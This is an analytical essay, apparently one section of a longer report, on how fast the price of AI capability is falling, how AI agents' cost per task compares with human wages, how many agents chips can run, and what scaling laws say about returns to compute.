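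They attribute the difference between closed and open models to competition. On GPQA Diamond, the rates are similar, at 5.3 for all efficient models and 4.6 for the open-weight ones. On the AIME papers, they are 11.7 and 4.7, so falling markups could account for much of the faster rate. But faster technical progress inside the closed laboratories would produce the same pattern, and public prices aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

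The single regression also assumes that the price of reaching any given score falls at the same rate. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, they found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A forecaster should therefore expect the price of matching a new result to fall faster than the average rate at first.

They also measured how much of the rise in scores was associated with higher spending. For efficient models on GPQA Diamond, scores rose by 1.30 a year on the stretched scale (the logarithm in the formula above). With the cost of the run held constant, they rose by 0.68, about half as much. The same adjustment reduced the yearly rise only from 2.6 to 2.2 on the AIME papers and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that this is because scores on those two tests gained more from reinforcement learning,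 in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. This training doesn't directly raise the cost of running the model.

The one-half figure applies to efficient models at every price level. Among the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records, the yearly gain was 1.00 with or without the cost adjustment. So these data don't establish that half of the record-setting progress came from using more inference compute, even though the record holders also became much more expensive to run.

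### Counting the cost of each finished task

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a larger estimate in September 2026, in *The Plunging Price of Thought*. They track the lowest cost of reaching each score, counting all the tokens used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists their five tests, all with data from 2023 onwards: AIME practice papers, chess puzzles, the first three tiers of FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond and a set of game puzzles. On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

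The rate of decline varied between tests, from 39–43% a quarter for games to 50–52% for mathematics. Over a year, that is a 7- to 9-fold fall for games and a 16- to 19-fold fall for mathematics.

How long ago a score was first reached mattered more. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of reaching a score fell by about 66% a quarter when the score was new and by 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and just under 5-fold a year. The pattern was clear on three of the five tests, and it agrees with the contrast Gundlach and colleagues found between high and low scores.

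The price of reaching a new level of performance can fall quickly. In one of Emberson and Roodman's examples, OpenAI's o3 answered 81.25% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. They calculate that the price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is far faster than the average decline they found.

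They suggest that the first seller to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive, but they don't test this. If they are right, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from using less compute. Buyers benefit either way, but a forecaster who wants to know whether methods are improving should count only the compute.

Emberson and Roodman also compare AI with earlier technologies. The price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025, and the price of computing fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. No technology in their comparison got cheaper nearly as fast as AI, but the data for the others span decades, which gave their declines time to slow, while the AI data cover three years. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the published AI curve is extrapolated before 2023. Emberson and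 Roodman warn against reading their numbers as exact, since there are several reasonable ways to take the average. They add that users save less than the figures imply because users don't switch to the cheapest model every time one appears.

### Pricing the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower price decline. It uses the kind of price index that statistical agencies build for products whose quality keeps changing. The index combines 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores.

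A simple index would follow the price of each model from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026 such an index fell by only about 7% a year, because sellers rarely change the price of an existing model. They release a better model at a similar price instead. Zhu therefore uses a "hedonic" index, which takes account of quality through a regression:

$$\ln p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

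In this formula, $p_{et}$ is the price per token of listing $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is the capability of the model, and $\beta$ is how much more sellers charge for a more capable one. The term $\delta_t$ is the price level in month $t$ at constant capability. Its movement has two parts:

$$\text{change in } \delta = \text{change in average log price} - \beta \times \text{change in average capability}$$

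The average log price rose by 0.07 a year, but the models on sale became so much more capable that the second part contributed $-0.58$. The sum is $-0.51$, a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's interval for those seven months runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 32%.

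Zhu also checked whether the capability scale was suitable for this use. Ten "anchor" benchmarks connect older models to newer ones. Six of the nine that Zhu could test behaved differently for models released in different years. Newer models may have seen the questions during training, though models from different years also differ in other ways. When Zhu rebuilt the scale without those six, the order of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the index fell much more slowly.

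A hedonic index uses the distances between models as well as their order, so rebuilding the capability scale can change the result even if the ranking stays the same. If the new scale places the models further apart, the same difference in price covers a greater difference in capability, so $\beta$ is smaller and each step up the scale adds less to the price. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, removing the six anchors cut the typical $\beta$ from 1.00 to 0.48 and the yearly fall in log price from 0.89 to 0.38. With Zhu's main method, which allows for errors in the estimates, the yearly fall went from 0.51 to 0.34. Across all the variants, the price of constant capability fell by 29% to 59% a year.

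Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not establish that it fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Whether the price rose or fell depends on which of three versions of the series is used. These versions cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, too few to refute the 13-fold estimate.

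These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper. The first version reported a faster fall, about 52% a year, and a per-task result that Zhu has since withdrawn. Its data ended one month later, in August 2026, when Zhu switched from archived pages to live ones. The median price change was zero among models with prices in both July and August, so the sharp drop in August came from the change of source.

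### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What it prices | Which models | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Cottier) | Tokens | Cheapest at each score, without reasoning models | To early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs | Efficient models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI (Emberson and Roodman) | Tasks | Cheapest at each score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
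| Zhu | Tokens | Whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4) |

Zhu's figure is low partly because it covers the whole market, while the other studies look for the lowest prices. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a minimum capability, and even that fell more slowly than in the other studies. It fell 1.6-fold a year for models better than the median of January 2025 and 2.3-fold for models above the 75th percentile, though the second figure has a wide range of uncertainty.

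The level of capability probably explains more. The median model of January 2025 was well behind the leaders, and cheap models could already match it. Gundlach and colleagues found a similarly slow 1.7-fold fall for their lowest group of scores. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall more slowly as a capability level gets older, though their rate after two years is still well above Zhu's.

Measuring price per token instead of per task can overstate or understate how fast an ability gets cheaper. Reasoning models answered with far more tokens, so their token prices made them look cheaper to use than they were. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their rates are lower than Cottier's. However, Cottier excluded reasoning models, and he found that token prices and total costs fell at similar rates in the six series where he could compare them. In Denain's more recent FrontierMath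 example, the saving came from using fewer tokens, which a price per token doesn't capture. If many models have saved money this way, Zhu's price per token misses a fall in the price of completed tasks.

The period each dataset covers also affects the results. Cottier's data include the first years after ChatGPT, when the market was new and prices were unusually high. Zhu's data include the first seven months of 2026, when the index didn't change. But Emberson and Roodman's data also run into 2026, so the difference in periods can't fully explain why the results differ.

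Contaminated benchmarks exaggerate the fall in cost in all of these studies. A small model trained on the test questions appears to match a larger one at a fraction of the cost, although it may do much worse on new problems. The spacing of the capability scale is a problem for Zhu's index and, to a lesser degree, for Gundlach's regression. It doesn't affect studies that follow a single score, because they only record whether a model reached it.

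The choice of test can matter as much as the method. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. An estimate from one test is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of work.

Emberson and Roodman's approach is nearly right for predicting when a particular new ability will become affordable, because they price finished tasks and follow the cheapest way to complete them. Gundlach and colleagues also come close. Zhu's index measures the general price of capability across everything on sale, but it is still a useful warning that much of a measured fall can depend on a few new models and a few doubtful tests.

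### From a yearly rate to a date

Denain imagines the first AI system that can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. Suppose a person would do the same job for $500. If the AI's cost is $C_0$ today and falls by a factor $r$ each year, and the human cost $H$ stays the same, the two are equal after

$$T = \frac{\ln(C_0/H)}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

The cost has to fall 100-fold, so $T = 4.6/\ln r$.

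| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Emberson and Roodman's average | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | Top of the range in Gundlach and colleagues | 2.0 |
| 5-fold | Bottom of that range | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone, with no help from chips or competition | 4.2 |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu's main estimate | 9.0 |

Zhu's slowest and fastest variants would give about 13.5 and 5.2 years.

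The cost of a new ability may not fall at a constant rate. If it fell by 66% in the first quarter, and the log rate of decline then slowed steadily to the equivalent of 32% a quarter after two years, the cost would match the human price in about 1.4 years. The slowdown matters more for larger gaps. A cost that started at 10,000 times the human price would take about 4.2 years to match it if the cost kept falling by 32% a quarter after the second year, compared with 3.6 years at a constant 13-fold fall a year.

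An error in the starting price shifts the estimated date of parity less than an error in the rate of decline. If the $50,000 job really cost $150,000, parity would come about half a year later if prices fell 10-fold a year and one year later if they fell 3-fold. Assuming a 3-fold decline instead of a 10-fold one for the $50,000 job delays parity by more than two years. The smaller effect of the starting price is reassuring for results like o3's, whose starting price is so uncertain.

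The formula also assumes that every part of the cost gets cheaper. Suppose a person has to spend $200 worth of time checking each result. The computing cost then has to fall to $300, which takes 2.2 years instead of 2.0 if it falls 10-fold a year. If the check costs $500, the AI reaches parity only if computing becomes free. Failed attempts also add to the cost. For a system that succeeds a quarter of the time, each success costs four times the price of an attempt, plus the cost of finding out which attempts succeeded.

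Denain's imagined job is a long software task, while the fastest rates come from mathematics, science questions and games. SWE-bench Verified is the most similar test in these studies, and its interval ranges from parity in 16 months to no parity at all. Two to four years is a reasonable central guess for reaching parity on such a job, but a forecast should leave a substantial chance that it takes much longer.

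## Comparing the newest abilities with the cost of human work

Forecasting when an AI system will match the price of human work requires knowing how far apart the two prices are when a new ability first appears. In December 2025, Ord tried to measure that gap in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* METR's time horizons had been growing exponentially for about seven years, but hardly anyone had asked how the cost of the work was changing. Over the same years, models had become about 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

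Rising costs don't necessarily make AI less competitive with human workers. If the best systems can do tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, AI costs stay at the same multiple of human wages. If costs grow faster, the newest systems become less competitive even as they improve. Ord compares this outcome to Formula 1, which shows what engineers can build even if the cars aren't practical to drive.

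### Reading hourly costs from METR's chart

Ord's "hourly cost" is the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the number of hours a person takes to do that task. If it costs $30 for an AI to attempt a task that takes a person three hours, the hourly cost is $10, even if the AI finishes in twenty minutes.

He couldn't simply divide METR's total spending by the horizon. METR wants to find the best performance a model can reach, so it keeps adding compute until the results stop improving, and it sometimes spends many times more than the result required. Ord turned instead to a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the horizon each system reaches against the money spent, with both axes on logarithmic scales. If spending $C$ gives a horizon of $h(C)$, the hourly cost is

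$$k = \frac{C}{h(C)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log h = \log C - \log k$$

Points with the same hourly cost therefore lie on a straight line of slope 1, and the line is further left when the hourly cost is lower. Human labour follows such a line closely, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The AI curves rise steeply at first, then flatten.

For each system, Ord drew the line of constant hourly cost that just touches its curve. They touch at what he calls the sweet spot, where the system's hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon, and beyond it the horizon less than doubles. The gain from each extra dollar starts to shrink before the sweet spot, and at the sweet spot it has fallen to the average gain per dollar so far. Ord is therefore slightly off when he says that diminishing marginal returns set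 in exactly at the sweet spot.

He also marked a "saturation point" on each curve, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer to what METR's headline figures measure.

| Worker | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost further along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
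| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | not stated | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for 2-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 | $13 where its final plateau begins |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | $0.40 | not stated |

GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. At the limit of o3's ability, it costs $525 to run on a task that a person would do for $180, and half of those attempts fail.

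Ord found a weak but clear tendency for hourly costs to be higher at longer task horizons, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend is partly due to unsustainable growth in inference compute. If so, practical uses of AI agents will fall further behind the headline horizons.

Ord lists several weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers few systems, and some submitted answers only when the budget had almost run out, which distorts the ends of their curves. He calculated no trend lines, and he plotted cost against horizon rather than release date, although his question was about change over time. Using release dates might not have helped his case much, because Grok 4 (2025) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) have the same lowest hourly cost.

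He also suspects that the OpenAI costs are several times too high, because METR still based its price estimates on o1, an older model. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest, though longer horizons still go with more tokens. If the true prices were a third of METR's estimates, o3 at its limit would cost slightly less per hour than a person, and GPT-5 would do two-hour tasks for $40 an hour. The claim that AI already costs as much as people therefore depends on uncertain prices. The ninefold rise in GPT-5's hourly cost between 45-minute and two-hour tasks is more reliable, because an error in the price would change both figures by the same proportion.

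### Longer tasks and costlier work

One reply to Ord is that bigger jobs take more work, whoever does them. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a system hasn't become less efficient if it uses twice as many tokens on a job twice as long. The paper reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of what a person would cost to do the same job. Developers can repeat such gains only until AI costs as much as human labour.

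Redwood Research expects a system's horizon to grow roughly in proportion to spending at first, at a small fraction of human cost, and then to level off. A more capable system's horizon stays proportional over a wider range of spending, so the system can do bigger tasks at the same fraction of human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the distinction with invented data and do not test it.

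This is a good answer to anyone who worries merely because the newest systems cost more per task. It doesn't account for Ord's hourly costs, because he had already divided by task length, but it does weaken what he infers from them. A new system can be very expensive at the limit of its ability and still be better than its predecessor at every lower hourly cost. One can check whether this is the case by fixing an hourly cost and comparing the horizons that successive systems reach.

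By Ord's figures, GPT-5 could do 45-minute tasks at about $13 an hour. OpenAI's o3, released about four months earlier, never costs less than $40 an hour, so it couldn't do any tasks at $13 an hour. That improvement didn't come from spending more. However, extending GPT-5's horizon from 45 minutes to two hours raised its cost from 11% of the human rate to 100%, which is inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense. GPT-5's headline horizon therefore reflects both a real gain in efficiency and a lot of extra spending.

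Denain objects that every model Ord used was at the frontier when released, which bears on how long the high costs last. At its limit, o3 cost 2.9 times as much per hour as a person. If the price of a fixed ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, that gap closes in six to eight months. The objection doesn't show that new abilities are affordable when they first appear, and the lag before they become affordable could still be growing.

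Suppose this year's best system costs the same per hour as a person, and each later year's best system costs three times as much as the one before. If each system's price then falls tenfold a year, next year's system reaches the human rate about six months after release, and the following year's takes nearly twelve. Systems released a year apart would therefore reach the human rate about 18 months apart. Ord gives no yearly rate of increase, so the true lag could be much smaller or larger.

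### The cost of a success

Ord's hourly costs are for attempts, and converting them to a cost per success requires knowing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Earlier in 2025, Ord had proposed a simple model in which an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task.

With a 50% horizon of $h$ hours, the chance of success then halves with every further $h$ hours of task length. For a task of $t$ hours,

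$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

A buyer who keeps retrying needs $1/p(t) = 2^{t/h}$ attempts on average. Each attempt costs $k \times t$, so

$$\text{cost per success} = k\,t\,2^{t/h}$$

The table uses an hourly cost of $10 for the AI and $120 for the person.

| Task length | AI with a 2-hour horizon | AI with a 4-hour horizon | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $40 | $28 | $240 |
| 4 hours | $160 | $80 | $480 |
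| 8 hours | $1,280 | $320 | $960 |
| 16 hours | $40,960 | $2,560 | $1,920 |

An AI that costs a twelfth as much per hour as a person still costs more than the person for an eight-hour task if its horizon is two hours, because it needs 16 attempts on average. If its horizon is four hours, it needs only four attempts on average and costs a third as much as the person.

The two costs are equal at a task length of

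$$t^{*} = h \log_2\left(\frac{w}{k}\right)$$

where $w$ is the human wage. In this example, $t^{*}$ is 7.2 hours for the shorter horizon and 14.3 hours for the longer one. Halving the price of the AI with the two-hour horizon would add only two hours to its break-even length. Matching the effect of doubling its horizon would take a twelvefold price cut, to $0.83 an hour. For tasks well beyond the horizon, then, a forecaster should pay more attention to the growth of the horizon than to falling prices.

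A buyer can also use the formula to decide how much to spend on each attempt. At $120 an hour and a two-hour horizon, GPT-5 would cost $480 per successful two-hour task, twice the human price. At $13 an hour and a 45-minute horizon, it would fail more often, but with retries each success would cost about $165. Several cheap attempts would therefore be better than one expensive attempt, provided retrying works and the buyer can recognise a success cheaply.

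### Testing the constant failure rate

METR found that when GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks near the horizon, it always passed some and always failed others. Random failures would have produced mixed results on nearly all the tasks.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in software repair. The researchers ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and all eight failed on 100 tasks. If each model had failed on half the tasks, and their failures had been unrelated, all eight would have failed on only about two. Faulty test questions could explain some of this, but many failures evidently depend on the task and not on bad luck.

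Retrying is useless for a task that a system always fails. A more cautious buyer would pay for one attempt and hand the failures to a person, at a total cost of

$$k\,t + (1-p)\,w\,t$$

For the eight-hour task and the four-hour horizon, that comes to $80 + 0.75 \times 960 = \$800$. The AI still saves 17% of the human price, but the retry formula gave a saving of two-thirds. The break-even length stays the same, because a single attempt lowers the expected cost whenever $p$ is greater than $k/w$, which is also the condition for retrying to be cheaper than a person.

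The formula may also overestimate the cost of long tasks. It assumes a constant failure rate, but METR's logistic curve, fitted to the logarithm of task length, falls more slowly for long tasks. If a system succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, its chance of success on tasks four times as long as its horizon is 20% under a logistic curve and 6% under a constant failure rate. With a 20% chance, the eight-hour task in the first column would cost $400 instead of $1,280. Any fitted curve gives 50% at the horizon, so the choice of curve matters most for much longer tasks, where METR has the least data.

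People can also reduce the cost of failures by checking the work along the way. Suppose each check takes a person 15 minutes and costs $30. With a two-hour horizon, 16 attempts at the whole eight-hour job cost $1,760 including the checks. If the buyer divides the job into four two-hour parts and repeats only the parts that fail, the AI needs eight attempts on average, and the total falls to $400, most of it for checking. The saving depends on whether the job divides cleanly and whether someone can judge each part on its own.

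Failed attempts may cost more than successful ones, which the formula doesn't account for. In Bai and colleagues' study, the models used more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but around two million for Kimi K2, an open-weight model.

### What agents cost in 2026

By October 2026, the best systems could do some substantial office work at very low cost. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks from five benchmarks. The agents had to find evidence in files, databases, documents and sometimes the web, then work out an answer or write a report. The table shows the cost at list prices and the average score for four of the models, each running as a single agent. The average weights each benchmark by its number of tasks.

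| Model | Cost per task | Average score | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.60 | 67% | $0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.49 | 61% | $2.46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.46 | 69% | $12.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.34 | 26% | $1.29 |

Astra and Opus 5.5 had almost the same score, but Astra cost 14 times as much. Opus 5.5 also cost less than half as much per task as Sonnet 5.5, although Anthropic charges twice as much per token for it. GPT-5.5 cost the least per task of the four, but it failed so often that each success cost more than with Opus 5.5. Astra's cost ranged from $4.76 to $22.08 per task, depending on how the researchers organised its work and memory.

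Sourati and colleagues didn't time people on these tasks, so nobody can calculate hourly costs from their data. But at $120 an hour, $0.89 buys 27 seconds of a person's time and $12.27 about six minutes. Few analysts could search several data sources and write a report in six minutes, so even Astra probably costs much less than a person for this kind of work.

That doesn't refute Ord, because his highest figures are for the longest tasks a system can manage. Today's leading models may well manage much longer tasks than these, and the cost of those tasks is a separate question. Employers' spending limits roughly indicate what intensive use is worth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That limit is nearly a third of the cost of an eight-hour day at Ord's rate, and the spending is in addition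 to the engineer's pay.

### Whether more tokens bring more success

Agents can waste compute, so a high cost per task suggests but doesn't prove that a system needed it. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on each task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

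We can't tell from these runs what a bigger budget would do, because an agent that gets stuck uses more tokens. Sourati and colleagues changed the budget directly. GPT-5.5 often answered without looking at the data, so they rejected its answers until it had taken at least one action. In another version, they rejected them until it had made as many model calls as a more elaborate system, in which a planner hands parts of the task to specialist agents and a verifier checks the results.

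On KramaBench, a set of questions about large collections of files, GPT-5.5 scored 22% by itself, 40% when it had to take one action, and 38% when it had to use the larger budget. The planner system scored 73%. The larger budget was also not clearly better than a single forced action on two other benchmarks. GPT-5.5 typically took one action and then repeated its answer until the researchers' software let it stop. For the three strongest models, which already investigated carefully, the planner system cost 1.7 times as much and lowered accuracy by five points.

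Extra compute helps when a system has a method that can use it. Without one, we would expect performance to flatten, as it does in METR's curves. An expensive result may include a lot of unproductive work that later versions of the system could drop without losing any ability.

These studies also suggest that an AI has no single hourly cost. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each software task would take a developer, and found only a weak relationship (a rank correlation of 0.32). About 7% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour. An hourly cost can be reasonably accurate for a large batch of work but badly wrong for a particular job.

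### How many agents the chips can run

Agents that cost less than people can replace much human work only if there are enough chips to run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could have generated at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. If each request included 8,000 tokens of input, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second, enough for about 570 million simultaneous users at 35 tokens a second each. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million tokens a second, enough for about 14 million users at the same speed.

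Agents often work with long texts, so the lower figure seems to fit them better. It is probably too low, though, because it is calculated as if every request were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, come from text the system has already processed and stored. Rereading stored text takes far less computation than processing it again, but it still uses scarce memory.

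Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, therefore use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports their estimate that these chips could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so 33 million would work as many hours as about 140 million full-time employees. Delays in building data centres could postpone the agents' deployment.

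Other estimates define a worker differently. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from a personal website, estimates only 6.8 million digital employees, but assumes that each can produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of digital workers on a narrow set of tasks. The number is about 500 times smaller when Epoch AI instead assumes that each worker needs as much computing power as a human brain. These totals are useful for judging orders of magnitude at best.

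*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the total capacity for running agents on all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips gained more from better memory and faster connections than from faster arithmetic. In a check with a real model, however, one of these chips delivered about half the throughput that Epoch AI's formula predicted. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of Nvidia chips should increase capacity per chip about 2.2-fold, compared with eightfold for the last change of generation.

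Demand may be growing faster still. In its May study, Epoch AI estimated from imperfect data that token use was growing roughly tenfold a year. Even older chips have become more expensive to rent. *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised the hourly price of an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026. If buyers compete for too few chips, the hourly cost of an agent can rise even while its methods improve.

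A count of agents also measures how much work they can attempt, and they will fail at some of it. If 33 million agents worked on eight-hour tasks with a two-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, they would complete about as much as two million agents that never failed. With a four-hour horizon, agents running on the same chips would complete about as much as eight million such agents.

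## Separating gains bought with compute from gains in method

Agents with longer time horizons get more useful work out of the same chips, so forecasters need to know whether longer horizons come mostly from extra compute or from better methods. If they come mostly from compute, progress should slow when budgets stop growing, whereas progress from better methods may continue. Separating the two requires an estimate of how much a model would improve with more compute alone, which scaling laws provide.

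### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the error of language models followed smooth curves, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute, the curve has the form

$$L = B\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $B$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The error $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

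Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. According to the exponents in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. This advice encouraged developers to build very large models such as GPT-3.

Two years later, researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models and reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so a tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the size and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions,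 over seven points higher than Gopher. It also took less compute to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, disputes DeepMind's reported confidence intervals.

Chinchilla is an unusually clean example of a gain in method because the compute didn't change. In most comparisons between models, both method and compute change.

### Whether the returns are as poor as they look

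Ord argues that the scaling laws "actually show extremely poor returns to scale", in the words of *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. He takes $\alpha = 0.05$ from Kaplan's compute curve. If compute rises by a factor $F$, halving the error requires

$$F^{-0.05} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

Kaplan's chart shows the error falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the error, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. He considers this extraordinarily inefficient because practical algorithms rarely have powers above 3.

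The arithmetic is right, but it depends on measuring progress by the reciprocal of the error. An error of 6 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, and an error of 3 means a probability of 5%. The same millionfold increase in compute therefore halved the error and made the correct token twenty times as probable.

Some of the error also can't be removed, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a floor of 1.9 for its data, so no amount of compute could halve an error of 3.4. The paper reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for the error above the floor, while the Chinchilla researchers found 0.154 with different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. Halving the error above the floor would take about 1,700 times the compute with the smaller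 exponent and 90 times with the larger.

The returns look better still if we measure what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, fits the capability $C_m$ of each model to its training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra compute helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. The average $k$ is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units. On this scale (before Epoch AI rescales it for the public index), GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Capability also predicts METR's time horizon fairly well, with the horizon growing as $e^{3.69\,C_m}$. Together, the two formulas make the horizon proportional to compute to the power 0.62. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a lower power, 0.454, from other data.

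| Measure | Effect of ten times the training compute |
|---|---|
| Total prediction error | Falls by 11% |
| Removable prediction error | Falls by 19% to 30% |
| Capability scale | Rises by over a third of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| 50% time horizon | Grows 2.8- to 4.2-fold |

If these relationships held over such a large range, the millionfold increase that halves the total error would lengthen the time horizon 500- to 5,000-fold. They may not hold that far, since Whitfill and colleagues' data cover only about four orders of magnitude. Within that range, the compute required grows roughly as the square of the time horizon, which is a respectable power by Ord's own standard.

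Benchmark scores are a poor guide to returns on compute because they flatten at both ends. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 1 to a model's $\ln\left(\frac{Y}{1-Y}\right)$, the stretched score introduced earlier. A model that scored 50% would then reach 73%, but one that scored 2% would reach only 5%, and one that scored 95% would reach 98%. Returns appear to rise and then fall, although the stretched score increases by the same amount each time.

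A small fall in average error can also produce a large gain in ability because long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. A model that fails at random on 0.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step task completes the task less than 1% of the time. If it fails on 0.1% of steps, it succeeds 37% of the time. The average error also counts every token equally, including the many easy ones, so a model may improve a lot on the few tokens that decide whether a proof works while the average barely moves.

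Returns to compute still diminish when measured by time horizon. Doubling the horizon takes three to five times the training compute, so if a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, value grows more slowly than compute. In the discussion thread, a reader objects that a task's value probably doesn't rise in proportion to its length, and asks whether anyone has evidence on how value changes with capability. Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures. His argument is good evidence that each gain needs much more compute than the last, but not that the gains are small.

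### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Ord also argues that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result without changing how steeply that requirement rises as results improve. He uses the estimate that better methods cut the requirement by a factor of three each year. This figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 230 models released between 2012 and 2023.

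That study fits a statistical model relating error to model size, data and date. It assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI's review of the field, Parker Whitfill showed that correcting this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

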